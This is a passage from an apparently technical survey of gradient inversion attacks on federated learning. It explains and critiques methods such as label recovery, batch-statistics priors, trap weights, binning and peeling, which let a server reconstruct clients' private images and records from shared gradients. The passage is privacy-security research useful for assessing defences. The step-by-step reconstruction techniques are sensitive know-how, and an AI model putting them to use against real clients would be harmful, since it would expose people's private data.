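| 128 | 0.565 | 0.726 | 0.406 |
| 256 | 0.597 | 0.739 | 0.556 |

The results in every column get worse as $B$ grows, but the activation function can matter more than the batch size. On Tiny-ImageNet, 128 images with leaky ReLU were reconstructed better than 16 with ReLU. In the ReLU network, at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, which probably gave the search much less information.

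Several dummy images can converge to the same original and leave another unrecovered. Overestimating $B$ makes this less likely because it adds spare dummy images. When Bouros and Liavas used 32 dummy images for a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, the LPIPS of the best 16 fell from 0.206 to 0.155.

On convolutional networks, Guo and colleagues found that the attack became less effective with larger batches, higher resolution, more training and greater depth. On CIFAR-100, it did worse against a single image on ResNet-50 than against 64 images on ResNet-18, which they attribute to local minima. Their result on depth conflicts with the earlier finding that depth makes little difference. In *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) also found that success is highly sensitive to the model, and concluded that the threat to practical federated systems is limited.

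The most pessimistic results for attackers come from *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, which tested five modern ImageNet classifiers at $B = 1$ with known labels. Its attack used cosine distance, total variation, signed steps and some additional information about typical activations. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image turned the result almost entirely to noise. Each setting had only one target image, which the researchers had chosen because it was vulnerable on Swin-T, so the other four models might leak more with different images.

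They argue that such failures mostly reflect missing information rather than poor optimisation. To test this, they followed a straight path from random noise to the true image and checked at each point whether a step towards the image lowered the objective more than any of ten random steps of the same length. For MaxViT-T, adapted to CIFAR-10, a random step lowered it more 76% of the time, so the objective gave the search little guidance. For ConvNeXt-T, this happened only 1% of the time, but the attack still failed. When they started the attack from a partly noisy copy of the true image, the result was only about as good as the starting point.

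This shows that gradient matching couldn't extract the image, but the gradient may still contain it. The exact recoveries by *SPEAR* show that a search can do badly even when the gradient contains the images. For the same reason, a defence that resists gradient matching may still fail against an attack that uses the gradient's structure directly. *FedFG* (2026), for instance, evaluates its protection of images only against the 2019 and 2020 searches, with tuned settings and total variation added to both.

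## Assumptions and prior knowledge that extend the search to larger batches

Gradient matching gets harder as the batch size $B$ grows, partly because each image has less effect on the average. If only one image in a dummy batch of 48 is wrong, the difference between the dummy and true gradients is 1/48 of what it would be for that image alone, and the squared distance is 1/2,304 as large. Errors in different images can also offset each other. In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) matched the gradient of eight ImageNet photographs with almost no other information. The reconstructions stayed noisy, and features of one photograph appeared in others.

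Attackers therefore use extra information to rule out candidates. Some of it, such as the batch's labels or statistics, comes from the client's own message. The rest is a prior, which is general knowledge of what data look like, such as the smoothness that total variation rewards. A server can get stronger priors from public images or from a network already trained on them. But a prior can make a reconstruction look better even if the gradient contains nothing about the image.

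Yin and colleagues combined several kinds of information in an attack called GradInversion. They applied it to ResNet-50 gradients from batches of up to 48 ImageNet photographs at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels.

### Recovering the labels

GradInversion first determines the labels by extending the sign rule for single images. When the inputs to the last layer are non-negative, that rule identifies the label from the row of the weight gradient that has negative entries. In a batch, positive contributions from images of other classes can outweigh the negative ones, so choosing the rows with a negative sum misses some labels. GradInversion instead takes the smallest entry in each row and picks the $B$ classes with the lowest values.

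Suppose two images produce the last-layer inputs (1, 0) and (0, 4), and their error signals for the first image's class are −0.5 and 0.2. The row of the averaged gradient for that class is then (−0.25, 0.4). Its sum is positive, but its smallest entry is negative, which shows that the class is in the batch. On ImageNet training images, Yin and colleagues' rule found 99.56% of the labels at $B = 8$ and 97.88% at $B = 96$, while the sum rule found 95.89% and 80.53%.

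These tests excluded batches with repeated labels. Yin and colleagues expect few repeats in random ImageNet batches because there are 1,000 classes, but this holds only for small batches. The chance that at least two images share a label is about 3% for a batch of 8 and about two-thirds for a batch of 48, where the expected number of matching pairs is about one. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, any batch of more than ten images contains a repeat. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) points out that neither rule recovers how many images share a label.

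The last layer's bias gradient does contain these counts. Let $n_k$ be the number of images in class $k$, and $\bar p_k$ the average probability that the model assigns to that class across the batch. Since each error signal is the predicted probability minus the label,

$$\nabla_{b_k}\mathcal{L} = \bar p_k - \frac{n_k}{B}, \qquad n_k = B\left(\bar p_k - \nabla_{b_k}\mathcal{L}\right).$$

The server has to estimate $\bar p_k$. An untrained model with ten classes typically gives each a probability of roughly 0.1. In a batch of 16, if the bias gradient for a class is −0.15, the estimated count for that class is 16 × (0.1 + 0.15) = 4 images. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives the right count as long as the estimate of $\bar p_k$ is off by less than $1/(2B)$, which is 0.031 for 16 images and 0.005 for 100.

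Estimating $\bar p_k$ is harder later in training, because the predictions then depend on the labels the server is trying to find. Once the model classifies the batch correctly and confidently, $\bar p_k$ almost equals $n_k/B$, and the bias gradient is close to zero whatever the counts are. If the server gets the counts, it needs no other information about the labels, because it can assign the labels to the dummy images in any order.

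### Batch-normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation. During training, such a layer computes the mean and variance of each channel over the current batch and uses them to rescale the values. It also keeps running averages of these statistics, which it uses once training is over. GradInversion compares the dummy batch's statistics with reference values and adds the penalty

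$$\sum_l \left( \lVert \mu_l(\hat X) - \mu_l \rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat X) - \sigma_l^2 \rVert \right),$$

where $l$ runs over the layers and $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the reference means and variances. If these come from the client's batch, they contain information about those particular images. If they are the running averages, they describe typical training images and serve only as a prior.

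Yin and colleagues mostly assumed that the server has the exact statistics, because some distributed systems share them. For eight ImageNet photographs, GradInversion reached 12.93 dB with the exact statistics and 11.24 dB with running averages. The older attack by Geiping and colleagues, with known labels, reached 11.70 dB, slightly better than GradInversion with running averages, but it did worse on LPIPS (0.749 versus 0.633, where lower is better).

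Huang and colleagues noticed that the published code of Geiping and colleagues also gives the attacker the exact statistics. They withheld these statistics and tried two substitutes. Normalising the dummy images with the running averages gave poor results. Normalising them with their own statistics, and penalising deviation from the running averages, worked better for 16 CIFAR-10 images but lost some detail. On ImageNet, this second method did not produce a recognisable photograph even at $B = 1$.

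Huang and colleagues also measured the effect on 50 CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-18 and known labels. Without the exact statistics, the average LPIPS rose from 0.41 to 0.49 at $B = 16$ and from 0.45 to 0.48 at $B = 32$. The paper reports both 0.41 and 0.45 as the average for the same attack at $B = 16$, so the rise of 0.03 at $B = 32$ is too small to mean much. The best reconstruction at $B = 32$ got clearly worse, from 0.18 to 0.29. They tested unknown labels separately on one batch of 16 and found a visible loss of quality, but gave no score.

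They recommend that clients keep their batch statistics private. Sending only the updated running averages isn't enough, because *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* shows that the server can often compute the exact statistics from them. By default, the new running mean is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch mean. The server sent out the old one, so after a single training step it can solve for the batch mean:

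$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}} .$$

If a running mean rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch mean was 0.80.

The paper tested this on 16 CIFAR-10 images and measured structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. On a ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution, the exact statistics raised SSIM from 0.030 to 0.054, and the reconstructed images kept some recognisable structure. On a ResNet-18 that normalises after each convolution, SSIM was 0.041 but the reconstructed images were meaningless, so scores this low are hard to interpret. The second network did leak when the client normalised with fixed running averages, as a network does after training.

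Many early experiments used fixed averages. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, found that the attack by Geiping and colleagues failed on a single chest X-ray when the client updated its statistics during training. The attack succeeded after they added a penalty based on the updated statistics.

### Agreement among several runs

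GradInversion also runs eight searches at once, each starting from different noise. Because the gradient contains little information about an object's position, these searches often put the same object in different places. GradInversion averages the eight images and aligns each one with this average. It then averages the aligned images and penalises any search whose image differs from this second average.

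Yin and colleagues added the components one at a time for a batch of eight ImageNet photographs:

| Information used | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting noise) | 9.96 dB | 1.351 |
| Gradient and recovered labels | 10.75 dB | 0.919 |
| Also batch statistics and smoothness | 12.06 dB | 0.655 |
| Also agreement, without alignment | 12.26 dB | 0.578 |
| Also agreement, with alignment | 12.93 dB | 0.484 |

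Even with everything included, the typical pixel is off by about 23% of the full range. Accuracy also depends on the network. These results come from a ResNet-50 that learned its features without labels, through self-supervised training. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave 11.77 dB and a ResNet-18 gave 10.73 dB.

To measure how often reconstructions from larger batches can be matched to their originals, Yin and colleagues used a network's features to find the photograph in the dataset closest to each reconstruction. They called the share of correct matches image identifiability precision. It fell as batches grew, but was still about 28% at $B = 48$, measured on 240 photographs. The share nearly doubled when they filled the batches with the photograph that had the largest gradient in each class.

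### Generators and learned inversion

A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. With a generator $G$, the server can search over codes $z$ instead of pixels for one whose image $G(z)$ produces the observed gradient. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, describe an early attack of this kind, published by Jeon and colleagues in 2021. The attack first searches for the code and then adjusts the generator's parameters, because the original generator may be unable to produce the client's exact image from any code.

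Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, replaced the search with a trained network. The server computes the gradients of images it already has and trains a second network to turn those gradients back into the images. For batches, the training compares the output with the true images in whichever order fits best. Wu and colleagues trained this network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which took about an hour and a half, and attacked 1,000 test images. The table gives the mean squared errors:

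| Model and batch size | Search with total variation | Search with a generator | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, $B = 1$ | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| LeNet, $B = 4$ | 0.105 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| ResNet20, $B = 1$ | 0.120 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| ResNet20, $B = 4$ | 0.125 | 0.086 | 0.038 |

For comparison, a server that ignored the gradient and always guessed the average CIFAR-10 image would have an error of about 0.06, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. On ResNet20, neither search beat that guess. The trained network did, but by a much smaller margin for four images than for one.

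Both methods need suitable public data. Bouros and Liavas note that a server may have nothing close enough to the client's images. Wu and colleagues' network worked nearly as well with 5,000 images as with 50,000, but its error was very high when all of them came from classes that the client didn't have. Adding random synthetic images with a natural mix of coarse and fine detail reduced the error to 0.015 for single images on LeNet, compared with 0.004 for well-matched data.

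Learned inversion hasn't yet been shown to work on large batches. Wu and colleagues tested at most four images and expect larger batches to be harder to learn. The server would also have to train a new inversion network as the shared model changes, because the same image then produces a different gradient.

### When a sharp image comes from the prior

A strong prior can produce a sharp, realistic image that is unrelated to the client's data. Yin and colleagues' comparison included DeepInversion, an earlier method that creates images from the labels and a trained network's running averages, without using the client's gradient. Its images had little visible connection to the originals, but their LPIPS of 0.728 was slightly better than the 0.749 of the attack by Geiping and colleagues, which did use the gradient. A realistic image of the right kind of object can therefore score as well on LPIPS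 as a poor reconstruction of the client's actual image.

Identifiability is a better test because ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so a generic picture of the right class would match its original only about 2% of the time. The 28% at $B = 48$ is far higher, which is good evidence that GradInversion recovered details of individual photographs.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared reconstructions with the prior. They simulated nine clients training a ResNet-18 on chest X-rays. Eight clients had between 8 and 512 images each, in batches of 4 or 8, and the ninth had one. The attack started from the average of X-rays in a different public dataset. For the ninth client, this average already had an SSIM of 0.37 with the private image, so a reconstruction scoring 0.37 or less would show no leak.

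Only the client with one image had reconstructions closer to the original than the starting image was. In later rounds, the other clients' reconstructions looked more and more like real X-rays, but none matched an image in the training set. One of these clients took a single training step on a batch of eight, so its result is a fair test of that batch size. The other seven took several steps, which makes the attack harder regardless of batch size.

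Scoring above the prior doesn't prove a leak either. Hatamizadeh and colleagues note that a reconstruction with an SSIM of about 0.5, well above the prior's 0.37, can still be unrecognisable.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* started some searches from a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, which in effect tested a prior far better than any real one. Swin-T and SwinV2-T leaked the image from any starting point, including pure noise, so an attacker wouldn't need the prior. The result depended on the starting point for three other networks. For one of them, MaxViT-T, LPIPS rose from 0.014 when the search started at the true image to 0.131 when it started from noise. The searches from noisy copies improved on their starting images, but the paper attributes much of the improvement to total variation, which removes noise from any picture.

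### Constraints from the gradient itself

Even if a network has no batch normalisation and the server has no similar images, the server can use the gradient to narrow the search. A fully connected layer's gradient determines the affine hull of its inputs, under the rank conditions described earlier. In 2026, Bouros and Liavas added these hulls to gradient matching in two ways. The soft version penalises the squared distance from the dummy data's inputs at each layer to that layer's hull. The hard version keeps every dummy image inside the first layer's hull and searches only for its coordinates there. For 16 CIFAR-10 images, this reduces the search from 49,152 pixel values to 16 × 15 = 240 coordinates, matching the $B(B-1)$ degrees of freedom that the layer's equations leave.

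They compared this with plain gradient matching on the fully connected networks described earlier, averaging over five batches. On Tiny-ImageNet with leaky ReLU, the soft constraints reduced LPIPS from 0.406 to 0.092 for 128 images and from 0.556 to 0.331 for 256. On CIFAR-10 with ReLU, the constraints reduced it from 0.482 to 0.206 for 64 images, but barely helped for 256 (0.597 to 0.587).

The constraints require enough active neurons. The Tiny-ImageNet network with ReLU had too few in its second layer to determine the hull of a larger batch. At $B = 32$, the soft constraints reached only 0.366, while the Cocktail Party Attack, which separates the mixtures in a single layer, reached 0.182.

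As in plain gradient matching, several dummy images could converge to the same original, and spare ones helped. The table shows LPIPS for the soft affine constraints on CIFAR-10 with ReLU, with the assumed batch size in brackets:

| True $B$ | Underestimated | Correct | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.236 (12) | 0.161 | 0.034 (32) |
| 32 | 0.221 (26) | 0.137 | 0.043 (64) |
| 64 | 0.261 (56) | 0.206 | 0.200 (96) |
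| 128 | 0.452 (112) | 0.474 | 0.483 (160) |

Doubling the assumed batch size helped a great deal for batches of 16 and 32 images. The larger batches had proportionally fewer spare images and gained little or nothing. The apparent benefit of underestimating a batch of 128 comes from scoring only 112 images. When Bouros and Liavas compared the best 112 images in both cases, the correct size did better.

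Labels mattered even more in the experiments with VGG-16, a convolutional network. There the attack recovered only the features entering the first fully connected layer, so the server would still have to turn them into images. Knowing the labels raised the cosine similarity between the recovered and true features, where 1 is a perfect match, from 0.676 to 0.982 for 128 images and from 0.614 to 0.957 for 256. These results used hard linear constraints, which drop the requirement that the weights add up to one.

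### Low-rank adapted vision transformers

Clients often adapt a large pretrained network without updating all of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them, so the server receives far fewer gradients. Badiya and colleagues studied this setting for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and add a list of numbers, called a positional embedding, to mark where each patch belongs. If these embeddings are also frozen, the server gets no gradient for them, and attacks often return the patches in the wrong order.

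Badiya and colleagues had the server prescribe a model with trainable positional embeddings in every block. They used the generator-based attack of Jeon and colleagues, with known labels and a generator trained on similar images. The extra gradients raised average reconstruction quality from 15.77 to 25.91 dB for single CIFAR-10 images and from 11.71 to 19.54 dB for faces at 128 × 128 pixels. The attack used the same kind of generator with and without the extra embeddings, so the prior alone can't explain the improvement.

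They call this server honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture before training and then follows the protocol. They also argue that clients would accept the added embeddings because they improve the model. But Geiping and colleagues use a stricter definition, which forbids changing the model to suit the attack. It would exclude a server that added the embeddings for this purpose.

The advantage also depends on the batch size. At $B = 4$, the extra embeddings raised the average from 12.10 to 20.97 dB. At $B = 16$ and $B = 32$ the gains were smaller, because averaging also mixes the positional information of different images.

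## Examples that activate a neuron alone

In a ReLU layer, an example contributes nothing to the gradient of a neuron that it leaves inactive. The argument that a batch's gradient mixes its examples assumes that every example activates every neuron, which rarely happens in such a layer. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, that example is called isolated, and the ratio formula returns it exactly, however large the batch is.

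Suppose a batch contains four records of two numbers each: $P = (0.1, 0.1)$, $Q = (0.9, 0.1)$, $R = (0.5, 0.9)$ and $S = (0.5, 0.3)$. The first layer has four ReLU neurons. For a record $(u, v)$, the neurons' values before activation are $0.5 - u - v$, $u - v - 0.5$, $v - 0.2$ and $0.1 - u + 0.5v$. The table shows a possible set of averaged error signals, with a zero wherever a record does not activate a neuron. The last column is each neuron's weight gradient divided by its bias gradient.

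| Neuron | $P$ | $Q$ | $R$ | $S$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| 2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | (0.5, 1.5) |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | (0.4, 0.7) |

The first two neurons return $P$ and $Q$ exactly. Neuron 3 returns a mixture, which the server can recognise if it knows that no entry in a real record exceeds 1. Neuron 4 also returns a mixture, (0.4, 0.7), but this one looks like a valid record. The server can't see the error signals of individual records, so it needs another way to tell real records from mixtures.

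### How common isolated examples are

In a large batch, an example can activate a neuron alone because examples resemble one another. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi describe each image as the batch's average image plus a deviation. If a neuron's random weights happen to give a strongly negative response to the average image, typical images leave it inactive and only unusual ones activate it. If every example instead activated every neuron with probability one half, independently of the others, the chance that exactly one example in a batch of 100 activated a given neuron would be $100 \times 2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-28}$.

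Some examples therefore activate a neuron alone even when nobody has tampered with the network. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, recovered 21.8% of the images in batches of 100 ImageNet photographs this way, using a layer of 1,000 neurons with ordinary random weights.

Pan and colleagues judge how secure a batch is by how many neurons each example activates alone. They guarantee reconstruction in a fully connected ReLU network if every example has at least two such neurons in the last ReLU layer and at least one in each earlier ReLU layer. The server can then work out from the gradient which neurons each example activates. Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so once the server knows this pattern, the equations for the inputs are linear. The server doesn't have to know $B$ in advance. In tests on medical images, faces and other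 pictures, the attack inferred every label correctly and produced more recognisable images than gradient matching.

Their analysis leaves out biases for simplicity. With a bias in the first layer, the requirement is weaker, because the ratio formula can recover an example from one exclusive neuron in that layer. Many batches contain both isolated and non-isolated examples, in which case the formula recovers the isolated ones and leaves the rest mixed together.

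Pan and colleagues consider a batch secure if none of its examples activates a first-layer neuron alone. As explained earlier, this claim looks too strong for wide layers. Based on this criterion, they propose a defence for batches with more examples than the first layer has neurons. They remove that layer's ReLU so that every neuron responds to every example, and report almost no loss of accuracy.

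An example can also dominate a neuron's gradient when other examples contribute to it. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) consider a classifier with one layer and 1,000 classes. If the untrained model gives every class a probability of 0.001, an image's error signal is −0.999 for its own class and 0.001 for each of the others. In a batch of 64 images with different labels, the ratio for one image's class gives that image a weight of about 1.07 and each of the other 63 a weight of about −0.001. Fowl and colleagues treat the small error signals as zero and call the recovery exact, though it is only nearly exact. The recovery fails when labels repeat, because the ratio averages images with the same label.

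### Only corners can be isolated

No neuron can isolate the record $S$ in the example above, whatever its weights and bias are. $S$ lies inside the triangle formed by the other three records:

$$S = 0.375\,P + 0.375\,Q + 0.25\,R .$$

A neuron's value before activation is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its value for $S$ is the same average of its values for $P$, $Q$ and $R$. If that average is positive, at least one of the three values is positive too, so $S$ never activates a neuron alone.

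Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, use this geometry to limit all attacks that rely on isolating examples with single neurons. The convex hull of a batch is the set of all weighted averages of its inputs, with no negative weights. (The affine hull also allows negative ones.) A server can isolate at most as many examples as the convex hull has corners. For random inputs with $n$ entries, they bound how fast the expected number of corners can grow with $B$, up to a constant factor that depends on $n$:

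| Distribution of the inputs | Growth for fixed $n$ | Growth for $n = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | $B^{(n-1)/(n+1)}$ | $B^{1/3}$ |
| Uniform in a cube | $(\log B)^{n-1}$ | $\log B$ |
| Standard normal | $(\log B)^{(n-1)/2}$ | $\sqrt{\log B}$ |

For points in a disc, a batch a thousand times larger has only about ten times as many corners. In all three cases, the share of examples that a server can isolate tends to zero as the batch grows.

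Diana and colleagues say this explains why isolation attacks get worse with larger batches. That is plausible for tables with a few columns, but it can't be the main reason for photographs. A small colour image has 3,072 entries, and in a batch of 100 such images, practically always every image is a corner, because none is a weighted average of the others. With that many entries, the exponent for the ball is 3,071/3,073, so the bound excludes almost nothing. Attacks on photographs get worse because too few neurons happen to separate one image from the rest.

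They also suggest that the limit may be tighter for real images, which often lie near a surface of much lower dimension, though this depends on the shape of the surface. If the points lie on a circle, for instance, every point is a corner, however many there are.

### Servers that make isolation more frequent

An active server can choose the weights so that more examples activate a neuron alone. Boenisch and colleagues give each neuron's negative weights slightly more influence than its positive ones, so that most inputs leave the neuron inactive. This "trap weights" attack raised recovery on the batches of 100 ImageNet photographs from 21.8% to 45.7%. The attack doesn't change the architecture, but the weights are recognisable because each neuron's weights add up to nearly the same value, whereas the sums of independent random weights vary widely.

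Tampering with the weights can also make recovery worse. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested this construction with one fixed setting and recovered nothing from CIFAR-10 at any batch size from 64 to 1,024. With independent random weights and no tampering, they recovered 99.4% of the images at $B = 64$. The construction failed because the trap weights nearly cancelled, so no neuron responded negatively enough to the average image to isolate unusual ones.

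Fowl and colleagues isolate examples by comparing neurons. They insert a layer in which every neuron measures the same property, such as brightness, but responds to all images above a different threshold. If the later layers treat two neighbouring neurons alike, the neurons' gradients differ only by the images whose brightness lies between the two thresholds. When only one image falls in that interval, or bin, applying the ratio formula to the difference between their gradients recovers the image exactly.

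This method also avoids the hull limit, because a bin can contain only a point from the middle of the batch. In the four-record example, the two entries average 0.1 for $P$, 0.5 for $Q$, 0.7 for $R$ and 0.4 for $S$, so a bin from 0.3 to 0.45 contains only $S$.

Fowl and colleagues put 128 bins in front of a ResNet-18 and reconstructed a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs with an average PSNR of 75.75 dB, with most of the reconstructions almost perfect. They calculate that 156 bins would recover just over half of such a batch exactly. Their formula treats every possible set of bin counts as equally likely, which makes crowded bins more common than if each image landed in a bin independently. With independent images and 156 equally likely bins, about two-thirds of the images would be alone in their bins.

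They also show that averaging over a very large batch doesn't protect everyone. A server that wants only one image can use a single narrow bin, which should contain exactly one image in about every fourth batch, whatever the batch size. This way, they recovered a photograph of a minibus from the averaged gradient of 16,384 images, at 161 dB. The number plate was legible, so they blanked it out for publication.

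Fowl and colleagues think that the extra layer would be hard to recognise from its parameters, and that a server could send ordinary weights until the round in which it attacks. But the layer's size can make it noticeable. At the usual ImageNet resolution, each bin needs 150,528 weights, so 128 bins need about 19 million, more than all of ResNet-18. The attack on a single image needs only two bins, and a network that already begins with a wide fully connected layer needs no extra layer.

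A later attack, *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the agreed architecture and changes only the parameters. It applies the same binning to a fully connected layer deeper in the network, where the division returns features instead of images. Photographs can be described as sums of a few strong wave patterns, so the server reconstructs the image by searching for as few patterns as possible that fit the features. The server also sets the earlier layers so that the features retain enough information to reconstruct the image.

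On a four-layer convolutional network, the attack averaged 104.89 dB for batches of 32 ImageNet photographs, 90.72 dB for 64 and 41.61 dB for 256. Without the search, binning the same features gave between 14.9 and 16.6 dB. The average probably drops at 256 because more images share a bin, rather than because every image gets blurrier.

These results are much better than the theory guarantees. Gong and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error, about 0.25 in their setting, and convert it into a guaranteed PSNR of 54 dB. That conversion is valid for pixel values up to 255, but they rescale their inputs to a much smaller range. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.25 is only 6 dB, which a plain grey image can match.

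A client that inspects the weights can also see the changes. Every neuron in the attacked layer has the same incoming weights, and most of the convolutional layers copy their input, which Geiping and colleagues thought a client could probably detect.

### Certifying that a record is alone

A server that can contact the same client repeatedly doesn't have to guess good thresholds. Diana and colleagues move the thresholds from round to round until each slice, the region between two neighbouring thresholds, contains at most one example. They recovered batches of up to 4,096 examples perfectly. But their method doesn't detect whether a slice contains one example or several, so it keeps halving every non-empty slice until the slice reaches a preset width. If two examples are closer together than that width, the method returns a mixture of them.

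This matters most for tables of numbers, because a person can't spot a false record as easily as a garbled photograph. *No More Guessing* therefore adds a test in which the server changes the later layers between rounds. This changes the error signals but not the records. Suppose a slice contributes $0.2\,u$ to the gradient in one round and $0.3\,u$ in the next, where $u$ is a record. The two contributions are multiples of each other, so the slice contains one record. If it contained two records, $u$ and $v$, it might contribute $0.2\,u - 0.1\,v$ and then $0.3\,u + 0.1\,v$, which are not multiples of each other. The full test divides a slice into several parts and can certify all of its records at once, provided they are linearly independent.

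On 2,048 records from a US income dataset, this attack recovered every record in 11 rounds and never returned a false one. The older method took 20 rounds, even with a width chosen to match the smallest gap between the records. After four rounds, it had found nearly 1,000 real records, but also about 430 false ones that the server couldn't identify. Both methods need the client to return with the same data in every round, which hospitals may do, but a phone may take part only once.

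### Recover, subtract, repeat

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi developed an attack called peeling, which needs only one round and also works for a passive server. It is based on Luby transform codes, which protect a message against lost packets by sending many combinations of its pieces. The receiver finds a combination with only one unknown piece, removes that piece from the other combinations, and repeats. In the attack, each example corresponds to a piece and each neuron to a combination.

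1. **Recover.** The server divides each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient and merges identical results. Each distinct result is a candidate.
2. **Identify the label.** The server passes the candidate through its own copy of the network and computes which error signals each possible label would produce. It picks the label that best matches the bias gradients of the neurons that returned the candidate.
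3. **Verify.** If even the best label doesn't match, the candidate is a mixture, and the server leaves it aside.
4. **Subtract.** The server computes the gradient that the verified examples produce with their labels, scales it by $1/B$, and subtracts it from what remains of the first layer's gradient.
5. **Repeat** until no new candidate passes the test.

The second and third steps work because an isolated example's error signal is visible in the bias gradient. For softmax and cross-entropy, if example $i$ is alone at neuron $j$, then

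$$\nabla_{b_j}\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_k p_{ik}\,\frac{\partial u_{ik}}{\partial z_{ij}} - \frac{\partial u_{i y_i}}{\partial z_{ij}}\right),$$

where $u_{ik}$ is the network's score for class $k$ and $y_i$ is the label. A server that knows $B$ and has a correct candidate can compute everything on the right except the label, so it tries each class in turn. With random weights, two labels practically never give the same value. A mixture produces error signals of its own, which almost certainly don't match the observed gradient for any label.

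In the four-record example, the first pass returns $P$ and $Q$ and rejects the plausible but false (0.4, 0.7). Subtracting $P$ leaves neuron 4 with a weight gradient of (0.15, 0.27) and a bias gradient of 0.3, whose ratio is $R$. Subtracting $R$ leaves neuron 3 with gradients of (−0.05, −0.03) and −0.1, whose ratio is $S$. If the server had accepted (0.4, 0.7) as real and subtracted it, the error would have spoiled every later step.

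So the server recovers $S$, although no neuron could isolate it in the original batch. The hull limit applies only to the examples still in the gradient. Once the server has removed the outer examples, some inner ones become corners of the remaining set. Any set of different points has corners, so a suitable neuron could always isolate another example. The process stops when no neuron in the layer is activated by exactly one unrecovered example. Each neuron can yield at most one example, so recovering a whole batch takes at least $B$ neurons.

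### How much a passive server recovers

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested peeling on a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. The table shows the average share of the batch that a passive server recovered exactly. The HARUS dataset contains measurements from smartphone motion sensors, and the others contain images.

| Dataset | $B = 64$ | $B = 128$ | $B = 256$ |
|---|---|---|---|
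| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Recovery is nearly complete, at 94–100%, for batches of up to 128 images from ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The paper gives this range for image benchmarks generally, but it does not hold for the other image datasets. Recovering 94.7% of 128 ImageNet photographs is a large advance on the 21.8% that Boenisch and colleagues recovered from smaller batches with the same number of neurons and no tampering.

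Recovery drops sharply between 128 and 256 examples because later recoveries depend on earlier ones. Each subtraction can expose further examples, but if too few are isolated at the start, there are soon none left to subtract. In one run with ordinary random weights, 1,024 neurons and 256 examples, five passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples. The attack then stalled at 61, or 24% of the batch. Repeating the procedure using only the table of active neurons, without gradients, gave the same 61, so the stall came from the pattern of active neurons and not from numerical errors.

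In this run, the attack first recovered unusual images, which looked darker than typical ones and activated neurons that few other images activate. People whose data differ from everyone else's can therefore face a high risk even when the average recovery rate is low.

An active server can keep the process going longer by adjusting the first layer's biases so that many neurons respond to only a few examples. Without similar data, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 98% of the images in ImageNet batches of 300. When they used one batch of similar data to set the biases, they recovered all the records in HARUS batches of 512. The theory of Luby transform codes doesn't guarantee such results, because it assumes that the pieces in each combination are chosen at random, whereas here the data determine which examples activate a neuron.

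All these results require the network to begin with a fully connected ReLU layer, while most image classifiers begin with convolutions. They also require the client to return the gradient of a single step. The passive tests used only freshly initialised weights, and training changes which examples activate which neurons. The experiments also used 64-bit arithmetic, but clients commonly compute gradients in 32-bit or lower precision, which would introduce larger rounding errors into the repeated subtractions.

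## Separating a whole batch exactly

The gradient of a fully connected layer determines a batch's inputs only up to the unknown disaggregation matrix $Q$. Peeling works without finding $Q$, but it needs neurons that only one example activates. Without such neurons, the server needs some other property that the true inputs or error signals have and mixtures of them lack.

### Statistical independence

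The *Cocktail Party Attack* uses independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed recordings. The attack assumes that the inputs are statistically independent and that their pixel values don't follow a normal distribution. A sum of independent quantities is usually closer to normally distributed than the quantities themselves, so the pixel values of a mixture of images should be closer to normal than those of a single image. The server therefore searches for $B$ weighted sums of the neurons' gradients whose pixel values are as far from normal as possible.

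The search also rewards smooth images and penalises weightings that are too similar, since otherwise it finds the same image several times. It adjusts only $B^2$ numbers, which is 4,096 for a batch of 64 Tiny-ImageNet images, whereas gradient matching adjusts 786,432 pixel values.

The table compares the two attacks on a trained network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. The scores are LPIPS, averaged over five batches.

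| Data and attack | $B = 8$ | $B = 32$ | $B = 128$ | $B = 256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
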